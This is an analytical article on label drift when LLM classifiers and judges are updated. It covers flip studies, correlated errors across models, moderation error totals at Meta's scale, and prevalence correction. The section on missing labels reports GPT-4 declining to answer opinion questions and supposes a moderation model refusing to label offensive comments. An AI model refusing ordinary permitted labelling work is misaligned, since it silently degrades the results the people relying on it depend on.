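Ma and colleagues studied updates on a task closer to what moderation teams do. Alongside their 1,000 general comments, they used 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic. They tested five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten pairings of an older model with a newer one as a possible update. They used four prompts: the bare instruction, the detailed one, the bare instruction placed after the text, and the bare instruction with two worked examples. Across both datasets, that gives 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 47 of them, by more than five points in 33.

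The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the general comments by 11.8 points on average and lowered it on the GitHub discussions by 16.8. Ma and colleagues suspect that the new model's different training method caused these changes. A more specific guess that would fit both results is that the new model flagged less. Only 4% of the general comments were toxic, so flagging less would mostly remove false alarms there. In the GitHub discussions, 43% were toxic, so it would mostly mean missing toxic ones. The prime-number results showed the same pattern. text-davinci-003 scored between 64% and 67% on the GitHub discussions, where a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 57%.

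The next forced model change seems to have had the opposite effect. OpenAI scheduled text-davinci-003 for retirement in January 2024 and offered gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement. With the detailed instruction, accuracy on the general comments dropped from 93.8% to 73.3%. The sample held 41 toxic comments, so at least 226 of the replacement's 267 mistakes were false alarms, a false positive rate of about 24% or more. Accuracy on the GitHub discussions rose from 64.4% to 77.0%.

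The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. When the alias gpt-3.5-turbo switched from one dated version to another, accuracy on the general comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the bare instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with worked examples. A team that had chosen the bare instruction because it was more accurate on the old version could therefore be left with the less accurate prompt after the update.

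Over all the updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the updates that improved accuracy, at least one previously correct prediction became wrong. The 10.9% is probably higher than a team would see from an ordinary update today, because several of the version pairs skip intermediate versions and Ma and colleagues did not subtract a noise floor.

In the GitHub data, 90% of the negative flips fell on toxic discussions, so the losses were almost entirely in recall. Discussions with hostility aimed at code made up 21.6% of the toxic ones but 33.3% of the flips, so classifications do seem to differ on comments like "This function is garbage". Politics accounted for 25.7% of toxic discussions and also 33.3% of the flips. These groups are small, though. Only 16 of the 74 toxic discussions had hostility aimed at code.

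### Flips far from the boundary

Under the simple margin model, only items close to the boundary change label. Ma and colleagues tested roughly this idea by running each model 20 times on every item, with some randomness, and measuring how much the labels varied. Labels varied more on items that later flipped, with an average entropy of 0.17 on the general comments, compared with 0.05 for items that kept their labels. But 63.8% of the negative flips happened on items where all 20 runs had given the same label.

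A model can give an item the same label 20 times in a row without being very confident in it. If a label comes up 86% of the time, 20 runs will all produce it about once in 20 tries. Ma and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which divides the scores by 0.7 before the model turns them into probabilities, so 86% corresponds to a margin of about 1.3. Some of the "fully consistent" items may therefore have been only moderately far from the boundary. Even so, an update would have to shift their margins by 1.3 or more to flip their labels, which is 13 times the shift in the previous section's worked example.

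So a small uniform shift can't explain most of these flips. Either the shifts were large, which is plausible for models trained by different methods, or the new models weighted the criteria differently. Severe cases made up 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the flips, which seems to favour reweighting, since a uniform shift should flip the mild cases first. However, an item can only be a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly, and the old models may well have been missing many of the mild cases already.

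Sheng and Lu (2026) report similar results for open models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, which covers six updates across the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with seven to nine billion parameters. They could read the models' scores directly, so they didn't need repeated runs. In one negative flip, the old Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor answered with the howler monkey. Low confidence predicted negative flips best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, and less well on harder tasks, but the old model's low confidence never fully accounted for them.

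Of these tasks, multiple choice is the closest to classification, so a thin margin probably still helps a team identify the items most at risk. The formula d · f(0) suits very small changes, such as a different rounding of the weights, but it could badly underestimate the number of changed labels for a new model.

### Judges that grade research proposals

Zhang and Yang provide the most careful recent measurements, though they measured scores rather than class labels. They had language models grade a fixed pool of research proposals under one prompt. For three open model families, they used exact copies of the old and new weights, so a hidden change by a provider can't explain the differences in scores. They also compared two dated versions of a commercial model, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

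They tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher and found that it did not hold across the three models. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 was stricter, and Gemma 4's average was too close to its predecessor's to show a difference either way. The table gives shifts in standard deviations of the scores. Turnover is the share of the top 30% of proposals that changed when one set of scores replaced another.

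| Update | Average shift | Turnover between versions | Turnover when one version scores twice (old, new) | Excess over noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 24%, 29% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 24%, 11% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 38%, 3% | 14 points |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | 0.73 stricter | 27% | 18% (new only) | 9 points |

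Subtracting one column of the table from another doesn't reproduce the excess for the three open families, because Zhang and Yang calculated it in a separate analysis, where turnover between versions was about 38%, 52% and 34%. The gap is widest for Mistral, probably because so many of the new version's scores are tied that the tie-breaking rule determines which proposals make the top 30%.

Much of the turnover for Qwen and GPT was noise that would have appeared if the old judge had marked everything again. Gemma had the smallest average shift but by far the most turnover beyond that noise. Gemma 4 marked the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and the strongest third 0.43 higher, and these changes nearly cancelled in the average. Gemma 4's marks also matched human reviewers' ratings more closely than those of the other five open judges, which suggests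 that the update was an improvement. A team could reasonably want that update, but it could still replace about half of the team's shortlist.

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it could still tell flawed proposals from sound ones. When the prompt asked for a list of defects instead of a score, it listed more for the flawed proposals. Rewording the scoring prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the lost spread in scores, and the collapse didn't occur on a set of code reviews. The failure depended on the combination of model, prompt and task, so a general benchmark of the new model would probably have missed it.

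A cut-off turns scores into class labels. When the cut-off for accepting a proposal was a score of 6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 33% of proposals. Much of this disagreement arose because GPT-5.5 was stricter overall, and converting between the two models' scales, using a conversion fitted on 48 other proposals, reduced it to 19%.

### A study that found almost no change

Not every comparison over time finds a problem. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 label texts for 14 tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a speech in Congress discusses immigration or whether a tweet criticises a scientific paper. They ran the tasks in April 2023 and again in November, partly because of claims that GPT-4 was getting worse. They saw no significant change: average accuracy rose by 0.007, and the average F1 score, which combines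 precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, rose by 0.022.

This covers about the same period as the prime-number test and concerns real annotation work, so it deserves at least as much weight. Part of the difference must come from what the researchers counted. Pangakis and Wolken report averages but not flips. On a thousand items, a gain of 0.007 could come from 7 positive flips alone, or from 57 positive flips and 50 negative ones. Averaging over tasks can hide even more. The text-davinci-003 update shifted the results on each of its two datasets by more than 11 points, but their average fell by only 2.5.

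The prompts probably mattered too. Pangakis and Wolken took their instructions from the original studies' codebooks and refined them on 250 human-labelled texts per task, which leaves less to the model's defaults. Ma and colleagues' results weakly support this explanation. Accuracy fell in 75% of their comparisons using the bare instruction, 55% using the detailed one and 45% using worked examples.

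The models Pangakis and Wolken compared may also have differed less. Ma and colleagues' models span a change of training method, whereas Pangakis and Wolken used GPT-4 both times, seven months apart. They don't say which snapshots they used, so it isn't certain how much the model had changed.

Average performance may stay stable even after a change of supplier. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) tested a range of models on nine tasks from management research. Wherever a closed model did best, they found at least one open model whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from it. A researcher could therefore find a replacement of similar quality, but two models that are each 90% accurate can still disagree on up to 20% of the items.

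The null result and the flip counts are therefore compatible. With a careful prompt, an update may well leave average accuracy about the same, but none of these studies shows whether individual labels also stay the same for a current commercial model on an ordinary annotation task.

### Labels that go missing

Sometimes an update changes how the model writes the label, and the software can no longer read it. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. The March version followed the instruction 99.5% of the time, but the June version did so only 0.5% of the time, because it had started to capitalise the first letter of the answer. A program that looks for the exact lower-case word would have lost nearly every label, although a person would hardly notice the change.

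Format failures can also make a better model look worse. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, compared with 52% of the March ones.

*Test Before You Deploy* reported similar faults in 2026 from a small manual test of Claude models on coding and formatting prompts. Some versions returned an empty structure where an older one had filled it in, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an unrequested layer of data. Such failures are easy to detect if the software counts the replies it can't read. But they don't always occur. The collapsed Mistral judge returned a readable score for all 252 proposals in Zhang and Yang's check.

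Refusals are a more awkward source of missing labels, because they depend on the content. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the opinion survey's questions in March 2023 and 22.1% in June, often explaining that it had no personal opinions. A moderation classifier could similarly refuse to label the most offensive comments. Suppose a new model declines to label 40 of the 320 toxic comments that the forum's old model flagged. If the software treats an unreadable reply as "not flagged", recall falls from 80% to 70%, although the model never labelled any of those 40 comments non-toxic.

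### Training models to flip less

Developers can reduce negative flips when they train the new model. They can combine the votes of several models, which evens out their individual quirks but takes more compute to run. They can also use distillation, in which the new model is trained partly to match the old model's output probabilities. It is difficult to keep the old model's correct answers without also learning its mistakes.

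Echterhoff and colleagues try to reduce negative flips by training a small set of additional weights on top of the new model for one task. When the model being trained predicts a token correctly, they pull it towards the new model's probabilities, and when it gets the token wrong, they pull it towards the old model's. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, leaving at least 60% of them.

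Customers of a hosted model usually can't do any of this, because they would need the weights of both versions. Sheng and Lu sketch an alternative that needs no retraining, in which the new model runs first and items estimated to be at risk of a negative flip go back to the old one. Their risk signals rely on internal scores that commercial services generally don't expose, and the fallback stops working when the provider retires the old model.

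## From a small error rate to a large total

Many of the updates measured so far changed several percent of labels. On a busy platform, a much smaller change can cause a lot of harm while barely affecting accuracy.

### Ten million posts a day

On a hypothetical platform, users write 10 million posts a day, and 1% of the posts break the rules. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The provider then updates the model, and the new version applies the same instruction slightly more broadly. Recall rises to 91% and the false positive rate to 0.7%.

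| Per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged | 90,000 | 91,000 | +1,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 10,000 | 9,000 | −1,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 49,500 | 69,300 | +19,800 |
| Innocent posts left alone | 9,850,500 | 9,830,700 | −19,800 |
| Accuracy | 99.41% | 99.22% | −0.19 points |
| Precision | 64.5% | 56.8% | −7.7 points |

Over a year, the update adds 7.2 million wrong flags. Accuracy barely falls because more than 9.8 million innocent posts a day still get the right label, and they swamp everything else in the calculation. Precision leaves those posts out. With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f,

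$$\text{accuracy} = \pi r + (1-\pi)(1-f), \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The change in accuracy is therefore πΔr − (1 − π)Δf, which here is 0.01 × 0.01 − 0.99 × 0.002, or about −0.0019. If more than a sixth of the posts broke the rules, the same update would raise accuracy. If only one post in a thousand broke the rules, precision would start at 15.3% and fall to 11.5%. Some real classes are that rare. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, though Meta counts views, not posts.

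### Totals, chains and thresholds

People often say that small errors "compound" at scale, which may refer to any of three calculations. The problem is worse than you would expect from the error rate in only two of them.

The number of extra wrong flags grows in proportion to volume. On a platform with N posts a day, the update adds N(1 − π)Δf wrong flags a day, which is 19,800 here and would be about 20 on a forum with 10,000 posts. An innocent post is equally likely to be wrongly flagged on both, but the total determines how much work the errors cause. If one in ten of the extra wrong flags leads to an appeal, and each appeal takes five minutes, reviewers on the large platform need another 165 hours a day.

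A small drop in accuracy has a larger effect when a result depends on several decisions all being right. Suppose each record in a research database carries 20 labels and is usable only if all of them are right. If each label is right with probability p, independently of the others, the record is usable with probability p²⁰. When p falls by 0.2 percentage points, from 99.4% to 99.2%, the share of usable records falls by 3.5 points, from 88.7% to 85.2%.

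A chain of classifiers can also reduce wrongful removals. If the platform removes a post only when two classifiers both flag it, and each has a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would wrongly remove 0.0025% of innocent posts, provided the classifiers' errors were independent. That is about 250 posts a day, compared with 49,500 for a single classifier. However, the measurements below suggest that real models' errors are not independent.

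Threshold rules amplify a change. Suppose the platform suspends anyone who collects three flags in a year, and consider a user who writes 300 posts, all innocent. The expected number of wrongful flags is λ = 300f. If the errors are independent, the number of flags follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and the chance of at least three is

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

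The update raises λ from 1.5 to 2.1 and the chance of a wrongful suspension from about 19% to 35%. An increase of two fifths in the false positive rate therefore raises the risk of suspension by more than four fifths. For someone who writes only 30 posts a year, the risk is far smaller but grows proportionally more, from about 0.05% to 0.13%. If all the innocent posts came from people who write 300 a year, there would be about 12 million such people, and the update would lead to roughly 1.9 million more wrongful suspensions a year.

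### When wrong flags fall on the same people

The suspension figures assume that every innocent post is equally likely to be wrongly flagged, whoever wrote it. That is doubtful when the errors come from an interpretation that the classifier applies like a rule, because people whose writing triggers it will trigger it repeatedly. The classifiers that over-flagged the word "you" would more often wrongly flag people who habitually address other users directly.

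Members of some communities may face much higher error rates than average. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested language models and purpose-built moderation models on reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Agreement with human judgment was close to chance and often below it, so a flag on one of these posts gives almost no information about whether people would object to it. On the n-word, the agreement score was near zero or negative for nearly every system.

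The number of wrongful suspensions depends on how false positives cluster among users, as well as on the average rate. Suppose a tenth of users write in a style that gives them a false positive rate of 4.1%, while everyone else's is 0.1%. The average is still 0.5%, but nearly everyone in the exposed group now collects three flags and hardly anyone else does, so the platform wrongly suspends about 10% of users instead of 19%. Suppose the update then raises the average to 0.7%. Suspensions barely increase if all the new flags fall on the group that was already exposed, because those users were over the threshold anyway, but wrongful suspensions nearly double, to about 20%, if the new flags fall on a different tenth of users. A platform that knows only its average false positive rate can't tell which of these will happen.

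### Why a shared change does not average out

Suppose 50,000 of the day's posts are so borderline that whether the classifier flags each one is effectively a coin toss. It will flag about 25,000 of them, and although individual labels may be wrong, that total will typically vary by only about 110 from day to day, because an extra flag on one post tends to offset a missing flag on another. The broader reading, by contrast, adds 20,800 flags every day, nearly all of them mistakes. These errors all go in the same direction, so they don't cancel out, however many posts there are. The same is true of any statistic computed from the labels, such as a prevalence estimate.

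Much the same reasoning separates one model from a large human workforce. Imagine that 10,000 reviewers each handle 1,000 of the posts. If one of them starts reading the rules more broadly, and that person's false positive rate rises by 0.2 points, the platform gets about two more wrong flags a day. Suppose instead that every reviewer's rate shifts by a random amount, up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' shifts and n is the number of reviewers, the standard deviation of the change in the daily total is

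$$19{,}800 \times \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With independent shifts (ρ = 0), the total typically moves by about 200 wrong flags. When a single model classifies every item, ρ is effectively 1, and a shift of the same size moves the total by 19,800. Anthropic makes a related point about persuasion in *Claude's Constitution*. Because its model Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

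Human reviewers are not independent either, because they share guidelines, managers and training. With a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives about 6,300. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. An organisation can therefore change how its whole workforce labels content at once. It will at least know that it changed the training, whereas a customer of a hosted model may not know about an update.

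People can also share biases that no manager introduced. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the example of men estimating how women would judge harassment. The men may overlook the women most sensitive to it and start from their own higher threshold, and both errors bias the estimate in the same direction.

### How far different models share mistakes

A platform might try to recover the diversity of a human workforce by asking several models and taking a vote. How much this helps depends on how often the models are wrong about the same items. Statisticians summarise it as an *effective number of votes*. If k models vote, and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ̄, then

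$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

With no correlation, nine models count as nine votes. With perfect correlation they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9.

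Some of these "errors" are probably defensible minority answers, since an answer counted as correct only if it matched what most of the 100 people chose. But even on items where at least 80 people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

The work closest to moderation is *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* by Li, Yu and Li (2026). As an additional check, they had 32 models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not, and compared the labels with at least 50 human votes per comment. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes similar calculations for models that choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) does so for the labelling of products for online shops.

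| Work | Task | Models or configurations | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | relation between two sentences | 9 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | better of two responses | 10 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | product labels | 21 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | toxic comments | 32 | 1.7 |

Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and at 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using the stored answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers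 at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared.

People seem to make more independent errors than models do, though the comparisons are rough. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it can't detect a bias that some of them share across many items. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three commercial models on 568 questions and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

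These correlations undo most of the benefit of requiring two flags. The toxicity panel's 1.7 effective votes imply an average correlation of about 0.58. If two classifiers each have a false positive rate of 0.5% and their errors correlate this strongly, about 0.29% of innocent posts will get both flags. That is 29,000 posts a day, compared with 250 if the errors were independent. The figure for an ordinary stream could well be different, because Li and colleagues deliberately sampled as many disputed comments as clear ones.

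Voting can help. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any of its members, but Kohli's panel never clearly beat its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes gave no way to tell which one.

All of these experiments compared models at one point in time, so they measured shared errors rather than shared drift. Two models can make many of the same errors today, but an update to one doesn't change the other. Splitting the work between two providers would therefore halve the jump from a single update, even if it did little to reduce the errors both already make. It would also give the platform an unchanged classifier to compare with the updated one.

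### Meta's enforcement totals

Meta publishes some of the few figures on moderation errors at a real company's scale. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of it, and less than 0.1% wrongly. About one removal in ten was a mistake. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total. The invented platform has far fewer errors, at 49,500 wrong flags a day, even though its false positive rate is much higher than Meta's.

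One of the two measures Meta uses to track these errors is the precision of its removals. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people estimate it by relabelling samples of removed content, and a third person decides when two disagree. The company acknowledges that even a small decrease in precision can mean many mistakes. Facebook's precision in that quarter was just over 90%, so 36.5 million wrong removals imply at least about 365 million removals in total. At that volume, each further point of lost precision would add about 3.7 million wrong removals a quarter.

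Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes the other measure, the estimated number of wrong removals. For each kind of violation, Meta multiplies the number of removals by the estimated share of errors, then adds up the results. A single average error rate would mislead, because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. The count can rise even when precision is stable, because Meta removes more.

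These totals do not demonstrate drift, because they cover decisions by human reviewers and every kind of automated system, and a constant error rate would also produce large numbers. Average precision at the end of the first half of 2026 was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, up from the levels Meta gave for late 2025. The only abrupt change Meta reports came from a bug in the last quarter of 2025, which more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period. Meta doesn't say how long that was or which system had the bug.

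### Meta's move to language models

On March 19, 2026, Meta announced that it would rely more on advanced AI and cut back on the outside companies that supply human moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to let AI take the lead only where it has beaten existing methods in every test, and to monitor each model for unexpected changes. Meta reports that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

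The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising the *Financial Times*, reports that language models had taken over roughly half of human moderation requests and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. Meta had also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own new model, Muse Spark. Switching models could change how existing policies are interpreted, although neither Meta nor the press has published labels from before and after the switch.

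Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people on average and catch 10% more real violations. But according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), employees who spoke anonymously to *The Guardian* in November said the systems misunderstand context, especially in languages other than English, and often remove legitimate posts. Some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, and users found it much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision.

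Neither account shows how accurate the new systems are. Infobae found no description of how Meta ran its tests, what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered. The employees can see failures that don't show up in an average, but they can't easily tell how common those failures are. The group Repro Uncensored counted 514 incidents of suspected censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. As Infobae points out, these counts don't establish that the decisions were wrong or that AI made them.

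### If the model still beats people

If Meta's figures are right, users could still be better off than with human reviewers after a small rise in the model's errors. This is a good argument against going back to people, but it depends on how many fewer errors the model made to begin with. If "errors" means wrong flags, a model that makes 13% fewer of them than people no longer does better once its rate rises by 15%. The rise from 0.5% to 0.7% in the running example is a 40% increase, and an increase of that size would leave the model making 22% more wrong flags than the people it replaced. A test from before an update therefore can't show that the updated model still makes fewer errors than people.

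The comparison also has to include both missed violations and wrong flags. The update in the example catches 1,000 more violating posts a day but also wrongly flags 19,800 more innocent ones. That is worthwhile if missing a violation is at least 20 times as bad as flagging an innocent post, which may be true for threats of violence but is hard to believe for mild rudeness.

A classifier with a lower error rate can still make more errors if it checks more posts. Human review is expensive, so a platform may have people review only the posts that users report but run a cheap model on every post. Suppose people reviewed a million posts a day with a false positive rate of 1%. If 1% of posts break the rules, the reviewers would wrongly flag 9,900 a day. The updated model has a lower rate of 0.7%, but it checks 10 million posts a day and wrongly flags 69,300. Whether users are better off depends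 on what the model catches in the other 9 million posts.

Even a lower error rate on the same posts isn't quite enough if everyone relies on the same model. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites a result by the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan that overall welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt one algorithm, even if it is better than each of their alternatives, because their errors now coincide. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of them got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Part of that gap arises because the models ranked the same weak applicants low, as a ranking should.

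*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a single shared algorithm makes people more likely to be shut out of everything. Kim and colleagues also mention an argument that applicants can benefit on average, since firms hire a similar number of people either way. That defence is weaker for moderation, where suspending one innocent user doesn't open a place for another. Shared errors do less harm if a person who judges independently hears appeals, so the employees' complaint about appeals matters even if the 13% figure is correct.

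So the objection holds if the updated model still outperforms people on the posts it actually handles, weighing both wrong flags and missed violations, if its mistakes aren't concentrated on a few groups, and if there is a working way to correct them. Under those conditions, the platform should keep using a model, but not necessarily the updated one. If the old version is still available, the platform can avoid the 7.2 million extra wrong flags a year. Whether the extra 365,000 violations caught justify those flags doesn't depend on how well people would have done.

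## How drift misleads the statistics drawn from the labels

Many people who depend on a classifier never look at individual labels. A safety team charts flags per day, and a political scientist tests whether two parties' manifestos differ. Both take a change in the labels as evidence of a change in the world, but drift alone can change the labels.

### One rise in flags, two explanations

On the platform with 10 million posts a day, the update raised daily flags by 15%, from 139,500 to 160,300, while the share of posts that broke the rules stayed at 1%. As with the invented forum, the number of flags alone can't show whether the classifier or the posts changed. The old classifier would have produced the same number of flags if about 1.23% of posts had broken the rules.

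| Per day | Before | After drift | After a rise in prevalence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 100,000 | 100,000 | 123,200 |
| Violating posts flagged | 90,000 | 91,000 | 110,900 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 49,500 | 69,300 | 49,400 |
| All flags | 139,500 | 160,300 | 160,300 |
| Precision | 64.5% | 56.8% | 69.2% |

The same ambiguity arises with LLM judges, as *Who Drifted* (2026) points out.

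### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The figure of 1.23% comes from a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels from language models. A flagged post is either a violation that the classifier caught or an innocent post that it flagged by mistake. With prevalence π, recall r and false positive rate f, the flag rate q is therefore

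$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (r-f)\pi$$

Solving for prevalence gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Before the update, the formula gives (1.395% − 0.5%) / (0.90 − 0.005), or 1%, which is the correct value. After the update, the flag rate is 1.603%. If the team still uses the old recall and false positive rate, the formula gives 1.103% / 0.895, or 1.23%. With the new rates, it gives 0.903% / 0.903, or 1%.

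So a team that corrects for its classifier's mistakes, but with outdated error rates, will report that violations rose by 23%. That is worse than the 15% rise in the raw flags. If recall has changed by Δr and the false positive rate by Δf since the team measured them, the estimate is too high by

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\Delta f + \pi\,\Delta r}{r-f}$$

Here that comes to 0.23 percentage points, and the change in the false positive rate accounts for 95% of it. The numerator is the false rise in the flag rate, and dividing by r − f magnifies it slightly for this classifier. If r − f were 0.4, the correction would make the false rise 2.5 times as large.

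Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the same mistake with two models instead of two dates. Measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's saves human labour, but it only works if the judge is equally reliable on both. On a set of biology questions, r − f for one judge was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Reusing the error rates on these questions produced a confident estimate of the difference in accuracy, but with the wrong sign. In simulations with a weak judge whose reliability differed enough between the two models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

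The formula can also give a negative prevalence. Suppose a class has a prevalence of 0.1% and an update improves the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.3%. The flag rate drops to 0.39%, which is below the old false positive rate that the formula still uses, so the estimated prevalence is −0.12%. Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), so a better classifier could make it look as if there were no violations. Even without drift, this replacement can bias estimates for rare conditions upwards, as simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) showed, because it removes the errors below zero and keeps the ones above. If a classifier flags nothing, no formula can recover the prevalence from its output. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that only independent data, such as human labels, can put a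 limit on the true rate in that case.

### What a review of flagged posts can settle

Human reviewers can distinguish between the two explanations for the 160,300 flags by checking a random sample of the flagged posts. In a sample of 400, they would find about 227 real violations if the classifier had drifted and about 277 if prevalence had risen. The corresponding precisions, 56.8% and 69.2%, each have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so a sample of this size is large enough, and one person could check it in a few days.

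This works because almost all posts are innocent under either explanation. Once reviewers know how many flags are wrong, they can divide that number by the roughly 9.9 million innocent posts to get the false positive rate. But a review of flags can't separate recall from prevalence, since the number of correct flags depends only on the product of the two. If recall falls from 90% to 75% just as prevalence rises from 1% to 1.2%, the classifier produces 139,400 flags a day with a precision of 64.6%, almost exactly as before, and the drift hides an increase of 20,000 violating posts a day.

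Reviewers have to read posts that the classifier left unflagged to notice the rise in missed violations, and almost all of those posts contain no violation. In a sample of 3,000 unflagged posts, they would expect to find about 3 violations before the change and 9 after it.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest handles the problem. Every day a language model labels a sample of content, and Pinterest uses the labels to estimate what share of views went to content that breaks a given policy. For rare violations, labelling errors mostly push the estimate up, so the team treats a sudden rise as suspect. It has the model label the same sample again and sends the flagged items that most affect the estimate to policy experts. Relabelling can expose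 a temporary fault, but a model that has drifted would probably repeat its new labels, so the experts' check matters more for drift. If the experts confirm that the labels are biased, the team measures the error rates again, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction and recalculates the estimates for the affected days.

Pinterest's rule of thumb is to correct the estimate once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured prevalence. Otherwise it publishes the uncorrected estimate to its dashboards. On the invented platform, the false positive rate is already more than a third of the measured prevalence. With its typical settings, Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average, so a false rise of 15% would set off an alarm, which is why the experts' check is necessary.

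### Published trends in rare events

The rarer the class, the less drift it takes to create a false trend. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

Companies already publish figures for classes rarer than that. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a later version of the measurement wrongly counted one more user in 10,000, the figure would rise to 0.08%, an apparent increase of one seventh. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can matter a great deal for such rare events, and that its future figures may not be directly comparable. Readers can only interpret a later figure if OpenAI also reports what the old method would have shown.

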